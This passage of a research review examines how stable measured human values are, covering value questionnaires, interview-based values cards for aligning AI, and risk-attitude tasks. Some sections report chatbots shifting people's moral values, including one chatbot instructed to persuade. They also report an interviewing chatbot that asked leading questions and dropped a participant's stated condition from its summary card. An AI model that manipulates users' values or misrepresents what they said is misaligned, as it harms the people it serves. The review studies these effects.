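The correlations fall over longer periods. *Measuring the Four Higher-Order Values in Schwartz's Theory* reports one-year correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 in a German panel that answers a 17-item questionnaire annually. The questionnaire combines the ten values into four broader ones: openness to change, conservation (security, conformity and tradition), self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature) and self-enhancement (power and achievement). Lake and colleagues found two-year correlations of 0.42 to 0.75, averaging 0.55, among 2,875 Australians. Only 39% of those who completed the first survey also completed the last. The people who stayed were older and gave more weight to security and rules, so values may have been less stable in the original group.

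These studies used different questionnaires, so the decline from one to the next could reflect the instruments. Older research with the *Study of Values*, a test that Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon published in 1931, allows a better comparison. Hollen's review gives retest correlations of 0.89 after one month and 0.88 after two. The average correlation was 0.63 among 84 students who took the test at the start of each of their four college years, and around 0.50 among 446 adults retested after twenty years. If the test's reliability is 0.89, a correlation of 0.50 implies that people's underlying positions correlated at about 0.56 over the twenty years. This is only an estimate because the one- and two-month figures come from a later edition, but the decline suggests that values drift too little to detect easily over weeks and substantially over decades.

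| Instrument | People | Interval | What the correlation compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's early lists, first version (Hollen) | 210 students | 7 weeks | Each person's whole ordering | Median 0.65 |
| Rosenberg's card sort (Hollen) | 12 people | 4 to 5 weeks | Each person's whole ordering | Median 0.88 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire (Schwartz) | Israeli students | 2 weeks | People's positions on each value | 0.66 to 0.88 |
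| Portrait Values Questionnaire (Schwartz) | German students | 6 weeks | People's positions on each value | 0.62 to 0.82 |
| 17-item questionnaire (*Measuring the Four Higher-Order Values in Schwartz's Theory*) | German panel | 1 year | People's positions on four broad values | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| Best-worst choices (Lake and colleagues) | 2,875 Australians | 2 years | People's positions on each value | 0.42 to 0.75 |
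| *Study of Values* (Hollen) | 446 adults | 20 years | People's positions on each value | About 0.50 |

#### Which way people change

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, looked for trends shared across people, which retest correlations can miss, in two long-running German panels. One followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, starting at an average age of 28. The other covered 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. In both panels, all four broad values changed up to about age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important with age, and self-enhancement became less important. Openness to change fell in the general population but followed a curve among the activists.

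The general panel did not use Schwartz's questions, and its two stand-in items for conservation were about having a happy partnership and having children. A rise in their importance between the ages of 20 and 40 may reflect little more than people starting families. Smallenbroek and colleagues used a separate sample of about 1,000 people to test whether the different questionnaires measure comparable values, and concluded that they do. Still, a person could come to care more about having children without becoming more attached to tradition or social order.

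Other panels also found change in adulthood. According to Smallenbroek and colleagues, Milfont and colleagues followed New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and combined the results into a curve for the whole of adulthood. Conservation rose and fell along this curve, while the other three broad values moved steadily in one direction. Because each person was followed for only three years, differences between generations could affect the shape of the curve. Leijen and colleagues followed Dutch people for twelve years and found change in every generation, most of all among the youngest. In studies lasting up to eight years, the values of adolescents and young adults in England, Germany, Italy and Israel changed at a low to moderate pace.

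A sudden upheaval can make the question ambiguous. When Sommer and colleagues tested the new European questionnaire in interviews with 21 people in Germany, Ukrainian refugees asked whether they should answer as they had been before the war or as they were now. The researchers added the word "now" to the instructions. Without it, respondents could have looked stable because they answered as their former selves both times, or inconsistent because they switched between their former and present selves.

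#### Important values last longer

Lake and colleagues also estimated stability separately for different levels of importance. For wealth, the overall two-year correlation was 0.57, but it was about 0.92 near the top of the importance range and 0.25 near the bottom. Most values showed this pattern. The main exceptions were benevolence and security, which most people considered important. Lake and colleagues suggest that people act more often on their most important values, and that acting on a value strengthens it.

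Their scoring may explain part of the pattern. Each score is based on the ratio of "most important" to "least important" choices, so important values range from 1 to 4 and unimportant ones only from 0.25 to 1. A few changed choices therefore move a high score further than a low one, which can make the estimates steeper at the top. However, Lake and colleagues found a similar pattern in the correlations between neighbouring values when people gave ordinary ratings, so scoring is probably not the whole explanation. In Hollen's rankings, the least important values were about as steady as the most important ones. The two studies agree only that a person's top values are the safest to rely on.

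### Why questionnaire scores repeat

#### Averaging over items

Averaging gives questionnaire scores an advantage over single choices, but the Spearman-Brown formula gives its size only for parallel items. More generally, let r be the retest correlation of a single item, c the average correlation between different items on the same scale, and n the number of items. If the errors in different items are independent, then

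retest correlation of the composite = (r + (n − 1)c) / (1 + (n − 1)c)

When c equals r, this is the Spearman-Brown formula. When c is zero, the composite is no more repeatable than a single item.

Schwartz's portraits lie between these extremes. He chose them to cover different sides of each value. Tradition, for example, includes both religious belief and contentment with what one has, and a person can easily have one without the other. Among the Israeli students, the ten scales had an average Cronbach's alpha of only 0.58. Alpha measures internal consistency and rises with the number of items and the correlation between them, so for a scale of three portraits, 0.58 implies a correlation of about 0.31 between different portraits. The two-week retest correlation of 0.81 then implies about 0.69 for a single portrait, compared with 0.59 from the Spearman-Brown formula.

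Averaging therefore explains some of the high coefficients, but far from all of them. The estimate of 0.69 also fits the only direct figures for single statements so far, Rehren's correlations of 0.68 to 0.73 for items in a moral questionnaire. A correlation of 0.69 corresponds to about 74% agreement after a median split, which is within the range for single choices between AI responses and below the figures for gambles and kidney patients. Single value statements do not seem to repeat more reliably than single choices, although the statements were usually retested after a longer interval.

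Scale length may also explain why personality traits looked more stable than values in the study by Lake and colleagues (average correlations of 0.75 and 0.55). Each trait score averaged four different items, while each value score came from a single item that people saw five times in one sitting.

#### Remembered answers

In one study that Hollen cites, 30 students took the *Study of Values* seven times at monthly intervals. Their retest correlations averaged 0.79 over the first four rounds and 0.93 over the last three. The correlations may have risen because the students remembered their earlier answers, became clearer about their views, or settled into a habit, as people did when they repeated choices between gambles.

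Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, replaced numbered answers with a slider to make exact recall harder. They gave 80 students the same moral questionnaire six times in a session of about 25 minutes and analysed the 66 who passed the attention checks. The students' answers varied much less from round to round than they differed from one another. Answers about harm and fairness seemed to fluctuate separately from answers about loyalty, authority and purity, so clumsiness with the slider does not explain all the variation. The slider limits the effect of memory but does not remove it, because students could still have remembered roughly where they had put it.

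The studies that lasted for years are stronger evidence that people are not just repeating answers they remember. Few people can remember which of six boxes they ticked beside a portrait a year earlier. Memory may well raise the two-week figures, but it cannot account for correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 after a year.

#### Abstract wording

Questions about concrete matters go out of date. Schwartz criticises political scientist Ronald Inglehart's short questionnaire, which classifies people as materialists or post-materialists by what they want for their country. When researchers replaced one of its goals, fighting rising prices, with creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. A statement that creativity is important to someone avoids this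 problem because it mentions no circumstances that might change.

However, people can rank vague words more consistently than precise ones. Hollen expected definitions to make rankings more stable, so a second version of the lists included them, such as "calm, willing to wait" for "patient". When 218 students ranked the new lists twice, seven weeks apart, the terminal list was no more stable than before and the instrumental list was less stable, with an average correlation of 0.55. The new version also replaced some of the values, but five of the six instrumental values that kept the same name became less stable too. Hollen's explanation is that people can read some undefined values unfavourably and easily rank them low, whereas the choice is harder when every value has an attractive definition.

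If this is right, abstract statements are stable partly because they leave open the difficult question of what they mean in practice. A person who associates "polite" with stiff formality can rank it near the bottom for years, while a developer takes that ranking to mean the person does not mind rudeness. But abstract wording does not guarantee a stable answer. Hollen suggests that many people have never had to choose between wisdom and a world of beauty, and so have no ready answer when a questionnaire asks them to rank the two.

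#### A flattering self-image

People may also repeat their answers because they describe the person they would like to be. But Schwartz cites research in Finland and Israel in which people who tended to present themselves favourably were no more likely than others to call values important. The portraits may also reduce this bias, since respondents judge how similar they are to someone else and see no mention of values.

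Self-flattering answers would affect the three kinds of stability differently. If everyone claimed to care about benevolence and to be indifferent to power, each person's ordering of the values and the group averages would look very stable. But people would differ less on each value, which would lower the test-retest correlations across people unless some consistently flattered themselves more than others.

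*Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* compared the stability of people's reports of their own values with that of reports by others who knew them, over three years. The two were equally stable, both in how a person compared with others and in how the person's values were ordered. Scores can therefore be stable without a respondent's private wish to look good. However, friends and relatives may also have a fixed image of the person, and it may be based partly on what that person says.

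#### Habits of using the scale

Some people call nearly everything important, while others stay near the middle of the scale. This habit can last for years and raise the retest correlation of every value, even though it doesn't reflect people's priorities. Suppose that habit, real priorities and random error each contribute a third of the variance in a rating. The retest correlation will be 0.67, but without the habit it would be 0.50.

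Schwartz recommends correcting for such habits, statistically or by subtracting each person's average rating from all their answers. He does not say whether the two-week and six-week correlations include this correction. If they do not, they overstate how well the questionnaire captures which values a person would put first, which a developer needs to know when two values conflict.

### Ranking, rating and changing the format

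Rankings and best-worst choices avoid the effects of people's habits in using rating scales, because nobody can put everything first. They also resemble real decisions, which often require giving up one good thing for another. However, an error in placing one value can affect the positions of others. If someone moves freedom up three places, other values have to move down, even if the person's view of them has not changed. A ranking also cannot show whether a person cares deeply about all 12 values or about none of them.

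The available retests do not show which format is more repeatable. Hollen's median of 0.65 after seven weeks and the German students' average of 0.73 after six are not directly comparable, because the first compares whole orderings and the second compares people's positions on each value. Best-worst choices had an average correlation of 0.55 after two years. In another two-year Australian study, summarised by Smallenbroek and colleagues, correlations ranged from 0.26 for power to 0.58 for self-direction. A fair test would have the same people assess the same values twice in each format.

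Schwartz compared two rating formats within the same group, the Israeli students, who answered both the portraits and the older survey of abstract values. After correction for scale habits, the correlations between their two scores for the same value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. They averaged 0.57, well below the average of 0.81 for the portraits repeated after two weeks. The questionnaires also differ in their items, so format alone does not explain the gap, and the gap would be smaller if the two-week figure were corrected for scale habits too. It still resembles the mismatch between people's choices among gambles and the prices they put on them. A developer who replaced one questionnaire with the other would see almost the same priorities for the group, but many individuals would appear to have changed theirs.

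## Values cards written from interviews

Values cards are harder to retest than questionnaires or standard card sorts, which researchers can compare item by item. A second interview might produce different wording, a different value or both. Nobody seems to have published a study that interviewed people twice and compared their cards, so the evidence comes from a trial that interviewed each person once and from studies of the separate steps.

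### What a card records

Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of values as criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might want one that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Being open is a practical requirement, while intimacy is part of what the person cherishes about the friendship. They call what a person attends to when choosing "attentional policies", and define a value as a set of these policies that people often use together and consider part of living well. A values card lists the policies under a title and a short summary. In a talk about the method, Klingefjord and colleagues explain that the language model generates the title and summary, which matter little, and that the policies show whether two people share a value.

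### From one interview to a moral graph

In the whole procedure, called Moral Graph Elicitation, participants first pick one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT. The questions come from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and someone who wants to know what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asks what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant offers a rule or slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects, or asks about a choice the participant has made or a person they admire.

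One participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. A language model rated this the most ideological opening answer to the abortion question. When the chatbot asked about a difficult decision, the participant recalled thinking they were pregnant in college and said they would have had an abortion. Since then they had matured in their faith and stopped being pro-choice. Looking back, they thought about how scared they had been, how others would feel and what outcomes they had failed to consider. They now looked to the Bible for guidance.

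The chatbot turned this into a card titled "Religious Adherence" with four policies:

- times when faith shapes what the user decides
- the loyalty and blessing the user feels in keeping to religious principles
- actions in keeping with the user's faith
- what follows if the user departs from it

The participant approved the card, but only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone, although the trial was meant to find values for a single model that everyone would use. The participant repeated the condition before the interview ended, but the card in the published transcript does not include it.

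The next step merges duplicates. Software compares the policies on each new card with a pool of existing cards, and a language model checks whether any close match expresses the same value. If one does, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents them. Otherwise the new card joins the pool.

Participants then judge which values are wiser. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another, and each participant reads three and decides whether the person in each became wiser. In one story, someone who relied on discipline feels exhausted until a chat about astronomy awakens their curiosity. Participants agreed that this person became wiser by moving from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". Such agreement creates an edge, an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one in a given context, and the cards and edges together form the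 moral graph. "Religious Adherence" ended up in a branch about religion, where the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience.

PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, picks the winners. A card's score depends on how many arrows lead to it and on the scores of the cards they come from:

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/L(u)

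Here N is the number of cards, the sum covers every card u with an arrow to v, L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and d is usually 0.85. Suppose people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A. A and D have each won once, but D scores higher because it also benefits from A's win over B. If the scores are scaled to add up to 100%, D gets about 47%, A 34% and B 18%.

### What the trial measured

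Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. After merging, 85 cards remained, connected by 100 edges with only one small cycle.

None of these figures measures retest stability, because participants endorsed their cards within minutes of the interview, and a second interview might have produced a different card. People also seem willing to endorse more than one card. When Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about their cards after merging, 95% felt well represented, even though merging gave some of them a card written for someone else. A person could therefore sincerely approve two quite different cards a month apart.

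The small number of cycles is evidence about the group, because the 100 edges combine many people's votes. Group results can be orderly even when individuals waver, as happens with average scores on value questionnaires. The procedure also removes edges on which people disagree, but this filter probably made little difference. In an earlier report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, disagreement over which value was wiser eliminated only 2 of 71 candidate edges.

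Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether cards apply beyond the question that prompted them. Participants saw six cards, some from interviews about their own scenario and some from interviews about the other two, and selected those that would be wise to use in their own scenario. They chose cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time and cards from the same scenario 38.2% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards generalise, but the cards could also be broad enough to suit almost any question. The software also showed each participant the cards most similar to their own, from a shortlist of popular and recent ones, which may have brought the two rates closer together.

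### What could change in a second run

#### The person

A person's values may have changed by the second interview, or the person may just think of different ones. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) suggests that people may not be able to recall all their values when making a single judgment, especially if the setting demands little deliberation. An interview should help because it demands more deliberation than a click, but it also builds the card around whichever story the person remembers. Someone who describes a pregnancy scare this month and a quarrel with a parent next month could get two different cards that are both accurate.

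#### The interviewing model

Interviews by chatbots are hard to repeat exactly because chatbots improvise their questions and companies replace the models. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, ran one-hour interviews with 20 people in October 2025 and 26 others in September 2026. The model that conducted the first interviews was no longer available for the second group, so they had to use its successor. A values-card retest spanning a year could easily face the same problem.

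Keeping the same model has a drawback too. If its replies bring similar ideas to every interview, part of any match between a person's two cards comes from the model, which can make the cards look stable. In an experiment reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), people discussed dilemmas with a chatbot. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, one model's replies to different people scored about 0.89, while the people's own messages scored 0.49 to 0.56.

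#### The summary

The published interview shows how much freedom the language model has when it writes a card. The card includes loyalty and blessing, which the participant never mentioned, and leaves out their comment about thinking about how others would feel. Another summary of the same conversation could easily have included that comment and left out loyalty and blessing.

*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports a test of this step on an interview about research. One limitation that the speaker mentioned appeared in only seven of ten extractions from the same transcript. If each run includes such a point with probability 0.7, two runs will agree on whether to include it 58% of the time. The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, varied between runs. Lower settings gave more consistent results, so summaries made at one low setting should vary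 less.

Two values cards with the same bias would match each other better than they matched the person's values, so consistent cards can still be inaccurate. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had a language model infer 20 people's values from a month of casual chats, then compared the results with the people's questionnaire answers. The inferred values matched the answers moderately well, but the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition.

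#### The merging of duplicates

The pool starts empty and grows with each interview, so a card that enters as new early on may have merged with someone else's if it had been written a month later. On a retest, the pool would also contain the person's own first card. The second card could merge with it despite small differences, and the retest would record a perfect match.

#### The wisdom votes

The last step is a pairwise judgment, so it can be as unsteady as other comparisons. With three stories each, 500 people cast at most 1,500 votes, or an average of 15 for each of the 100 edges. If 60% of the population thought one value wiser than another, a random group of 15 voters would fail to give it a majority 21% of the time. PageRank can magnify such a reversal. In the example with three cards, reversing the vote between A and D raises A to 57% and drops D from first place to a tie for last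 with B, at 21% each.

The votes also depend on the stories. GPT-4 writes each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A story about an enthusiast who drifted between hobbies until discipline helped them finish something might win votes for the opposite edge. The software also picks stories related to the participant's own card, so a participant whose card changed on the retest would probably vote on different pairs of values.

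### Are the underlying values stable?

The main argument for stability is that cards record how people have made real choices, and a person's history will be much the same next month. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people learn what to attend to under a value only by living by it regularly, which makes a value hard to fabricate and hard for a political campaign to change. The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that the values its chatbot uncovers are deep enough to matter in a "timeless way".

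Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a record of choices mixes values with impulses, addictions, social pressure and passing fads, and contains nothing to tell them apart. They propose more structured descriptions of values, including values cards, to separate enduring values from fleeting preferences. If choices are unstable because of temporary influences, descriptions that leave those influences out should be more stable.

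But removing slogans could make answers less repeatable. A person who opens with "abortion is murder" may well say the same a year later, but describe the memories and feelings that the chatbot's questions bring up differently each time. The card might describe what they care about better than the slogan does and still have lower retest agreement. Edelman and colleagues also warn that when people simply accept a model's suggestions, researchers cannot easily tell these from the views people would have offered themselves. They are criticizing unstructured text, but the criticism applies to interviews too. Just before writing "Religious Adherence", the chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made the participant feel more confident and more aligned with their values, and the participant said yes to both.

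Lasting values may also be of little use for predicting particular decisions. Su and colleagues used their interviews to predict how the same 46 people would answer 25 dilemmas. A language model given the full transcript was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% with no information about the person and 40.7% for always guessing the other participants' most common answer. An AI auditor found that for 85% of the errors on multiple-choice questions, the transcript contained nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did help the model identify people's personality types. But they covered ten general areas of life, while a values-card interview covers one specific situation, so it may be more useful for predicting how the person would handle that situation.

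### When the interview changes the answer

Moral learning should change some cards over time, and the interview may speed up that learning. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that 71% of participants in the trial said the process had clarified their thinking.

A conversation can also shift values without anyone intending it. Rahman and colleagues gave 200 American adults three dilemmas between personal interests and obligations to others. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and completed a different third of the items in a newer version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots had instructions to help people reason without promoting values or recommending a decision. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma.

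Compared with the readers, people who had talked with a chatbot moved towards personal values and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Most of the change came from self-enhancement values (power and achievement). By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. The conversations did not make people's value priorities detectably more alike, and how much people liked the chatbot did not predict how far they moved. The people who chatted spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma than the readers, so extra time to think could explain some of the effect.

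An interviewing chatbot writes its card when a shift of this kind would be strongest, and a retest might not detect it. If both interviews shift a person's priorities in the same direction, the two cards will agree but misrepresent the person's usual priorities.

Changes can last longer when a chatbot is trying to persuade. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. For four of the acts, participants then talked with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. For another four, they had neutral conversations that weren't about morality. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower averaged 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 straight after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings after neutral conversations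 did not change significantly. The persuasive chatbot argued towards the middle of the scale, or in a random direction if the first rating was exactly in the middle. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

A values interview does not present arguments for a position, but the wisdom stories come closer to doing so. Klingefjord and colleagues report in an appendix that 89% of participants whose value ranked lower endorsed the winning value over their own. In their main text, the 89% refers to a weaker claim, that the person's value had ended up in a fair position. If the appendix is right, many people would have reason to give the winning value in a second interview. A retest that counted this change as instability would penalise the procedure for the learning it is meant to encourage.

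### Scoring whether two cards match

The rules for merging duplicate cards are strict. Two cards express the same value only if someone following one would attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other. The person who produced one card must also feel that the other fully captures what they care about. The cards must be about equally detailed, and both people would have to regard any remaining difference as an oversight.

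A more lenient score counts the policies two cards share. If a second interview with the participant described above replaced the policy about loyalty and blessing with one about how others would feel, the two cards would share three of five distinct policies, an overlap of 60%, but would fail the strict test. Raters should not know which cards come from the same person, and they should see only the policies, because a different title doesn't necessarily mean a different value.

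Software can also score similarity in meaning, but two cards about abortion will score as similar even if they come from different people. Rahman and colleagues faced a similar problem when they checked whether people's advice echoed their chatbot. They compared each person's advice with that person's own conversation and with someone else's conversation about the same dilemma with the same model. A retest could likewise compare a person's second card with their own first card and with another person's card on the same topic, then use the difference between the two scores.

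Exact matches also need a chance baseline. In the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 interviews in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These produced 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came from 22% of the interviews. Two of these interviews would match between about 6% and 14% of the time, depending on how the other values were distributed. If chance agreement is 10%, a card that came back in 42% of second interviews would have a kappa of 0.36. That equals the kappa for 68% agreement between two evenly chosen AI responses, so a retest figure for cards could be much lower than the one for choices and still show equal agreement beyond chance.

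For training, the most relevant score may be how often two cards lead to the same decisions. Annotators or a language model could use each card to choose between the same pairs of AI responses. Cards with different wording might lead to the same choice nearly every time, while changing one policy on a card might reverse many choices.

### A retest that separates the causes

Interviewing people twice and counting matches would combine all these sources of variation. Repeating one step at a time would separate them.

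| Step to repeat | What stays the same | What a mismatch would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Summary by the same model | Transcript | Randomness in writing the card |
| Summary by another model | Transcript | Differences between summarising models |
| Interview by the same model | Scenario and summarising model | Changes in the person or the conversation, plus randomness in the summary |
| Interview by another model | Scenario and summarising model | The interviewer's influence as well |
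| Merging, with the cards in a new order | All the cards | Dependence on the pool |
| Wisdom votes on the same stories | Voters and stories | Noise or drift in the votes |
| Wisdom votes on rewritten or reversed stories | Voters and pairs of values | The influence of the story |

Suppose two cards written from the same transcript express the same value 80% of the time, while cards from two interviews with the same person match 55% of the time. The 25-point difference would come from the person and the conversation. The 20% mismatch between cards from the same transcript would come from the summarising, and would be relatively easy to reduce, for example by generating several cards and letting the person choose. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) used a similar approach. Three language models each analysed one interview six times, and the researchers kept the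 themes that appeared in at least half of a model's runs.

To test whether differences between a person's two cards come partly from the conversation, researchers could give half the participants the same fixed list of questions both times. If their cards matched better than the other half's, the chatbot's improvised questions would be one cause of the variation. Su and colleagues found that fixed follow-up questions were about as useful as improvised ones for predicting choices, though neither kind helped much.

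Another group should have its first interview at the second session. If its cards differed systematically from the second cards of people who had already been interviewed, the first interview must have affected those second cards. Everyone should complete a short value questionnaire before each interview, so that their answers are recorded before that conversation can influence them. Participants should cast their wisdom votes after the last interview, so that the stories cannot shape the second card.

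When a person's two cards differ, the researchers could show the person both, without saying which came first, and ask whether moving from one to the other would be a gain in wisdom. People who had learned something should usually favour the later card. If the differences were only noise, people should favour the earlier and later cards about equally often.

The same people should also choose between pairs of AI responses to the same scenarios at both sessions, so that cards and choices can be compared directly. Some should return after two weeks and others after six months, to separate drift from noise. With 200 people in a group and one card each, the 95% interval around an agreement rate of 50% would be about seven percentage points either way.

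## Risk attitudes and consumer preferences: statements and choices retested in the same people

Nobody seems to have retested values cards and choices in the same people, but psychologists have run similar tests on attitudes to risk. They ask people how willing they are to take risks, watch them gamble, and repeat both measures months later. Rehren's comparison of dilemmas with moral statements was hard to interpret because different people supplied the two sets of answers. The risk studies avoid this problem by testing the same people on both measures.

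### Attitudes to risk after six months

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin on 39 measures of risk taking. Twenty-two were self-ratings, including answers to "Are you generally a risk-taking person or do you try to avoid risks?" and scales for areas such as health, driving and investment. Nine were scores from behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that could burst, and most of these tasks paid real money. The other eight measured how often people did risky things in daily life, such as smoking or gambling.

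After six months, 109 participants repeated the whole set of measures. The retest correlation averaged 0.68 for self-ratings, 0.65 for reported behaviour and 0.46 for tasks. If people were split at the median each time, about 74% would fall in the same half both times on a typical self-rating, and 65% on a typical task. Frey and colleagues estimate the difference in correlation between self-ratings and tasks at 0.22, with a credible range of 0.04 to 0.39, so it is probably real but could be small.

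They also extracted a general factor, a single score for what the measures have in common, which had a retest correlation of 0.85. The tasks contributed almost nothing to it because they had little in common with the other measures or with each other. Pairs of self-ratings correlated at 0.20 on average, and pairs of tasks at 0.08. Averaging improves stability less when the scores overlap so little. By the formula for composites, an average of all nine task scores would have a retest correlation of about 0.67, no better than one typical self-rating scale. A separate factor for the lottery tasks was not much more stable than the tasks it combined.

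### Larger collections of retests

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 risk measures from long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. Using a model that separates random error from real change over time, they estimated reliability at 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for reported behaviour and 0.25 for tasks.

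Questionnaires often look more stable than choices because their scores average several items, but here most of the self-ratings were single questions, while most of the tasks had several trials. The evidence on tasks is limited, because they supplied only about 2% of the retest correlations and dealt mainly with financial matters such as investment, gambling and insurance.

Research on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of long-term goals, shows a similar gap. Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, found high retest reliability for questionnaires and much lower reliability for tasks, both in earlier studies and in their own sample of 150 people, who repeated 37 tasks and more than 20 questionnaires. The average interval between tests was 115 days, according to a poster on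 the project, *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (2017).

*Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019) reports average intraclass correlations of 0.80 for questionnaires and 0.45 for tasks in the same people. Intraclass correlations are closely related to the retest correlation, but the version named in the paper measures the reliability of a person's average over both sessions. If both figures use this version, the reliability of a single session is about 0.67 for questionnaires and 0.29 for tasks, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

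| Study | Time between sessions | Self-ratings or questionnaires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | Six months | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Bagaïni and colleagues | Various, with lasting change modelled separately | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Eisenberg and colleagues, converted to one session | 115 days on average | About 0.67 | About 0.29 |

In the self-regulation study, reliability varied much more among tasks than among questionnaires, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.06. Discounting tasks, in which people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, were among the more reliable. Many of the other tasks measure how fast or accurately people respond, which has little to do with preference, so the low average for tasks is a poor guide to how stable people's choices between two options are.

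### Repeatable choices with unstable scores

A retest correlation of 0.25 or 0.46 is compatible with the 82% agreement that Loomes and Sugden found for repeated gambles. Suppose everyone faces the same ten pairs of gambles, leans towards the safer one in five pairs and the riskier one in the other five, and follows that leaning 90% of the time. Each person will repeat 82% of their choices on average. But the number of risky gambles chosen will differ between people only by chance, so the retest correlation of that number will be zero.

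A measure can also have a high retest correlation when people often change their individual choices. Suppose half the people take the riskier gamble 30% of the time, whatever the pair, and the other half take it 70% of the time. Each person will repeat only 58% of their choices. But the number of risky choices each person makes over 100 pairs will have a retest correlation of about 0.95, because it clearly separates the two groups. The risk studies therefore show that the tasks are poor at ranking people, but not how often people repeat a particular choice.

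In *The reliability paradox* (2018), Hedge, Powell and Sumner explained why a well-designed task may be especially bad at ranking people. They had three groups of 42 to 62 students repeat a set of classic tasks after three weeks. Experimenters favour tasks that affect everyone in much the same way, because a uniform effect is easy to detect in a small group. In the Stroop task, for instance, people name the ink colour of a word, and nearly everyone slows down when the word spells a different colour.

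Suppose the average delay is 80 milliseconds, people's true delays have a standard deviation of 15, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 20. Almost everyone will show a delay, but because people differ so little, the measure's reliability will be only 15² / (15² + 20²), or 0.36. Enkavi and colleagues attribute the lower reliability of their tasks to this low variation between people.

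Frey and colleagues checked whether self-ratings were stable merely because everyone gave the same answer. They ruled this out by comparing each measure's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), which was similar for self-ratings (0.32) and tasks (0.30). But the observed spread includes random error as well as lasting differences between people. Since task scores had a similar total spread and a lower retest correlation, a smaller part of their spread must reflect lasting differences.

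Questionnaires and tasks may also measure different things. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026) points out that a questionnaire covers behaviour over weeks or years, while a task records what someone does in one session. A person who says they generally avoid risks may be averaging many remembered episodes, so even a single question can work somewhat like a composite score. Frey and colleagues similarly suggest that people answer such questions by recalling typical situations from their own lives. People could give the same answer on a retest for that reason, or because they have a fixed idea of themselves.

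### Correcting for measurement error

If noise in the tasks hides a real connection with self-ratings, correcting for it should raise the correlation between them. Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.06 between self-ratings and tasks. The standard correction, with reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.46, raises this only to about 0.11. Frey and colleagues also corrected each correlation separately and found that self-ratings and tasks were still only weakly related. Bagaïni and colleagues report that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in correlations between different risk measures.

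Correcting for measurement error has more effect when the observed correlation is already moderate. For example, a correlation of 0.3 between two measures that each have a reliability of 0.5 becomes 0.6. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv showed in 2019 that this kind of correction can narrow gaps between experimental measures. But measurement error does not seem to be the main reason risk questionnaires and risk tasks give different results.

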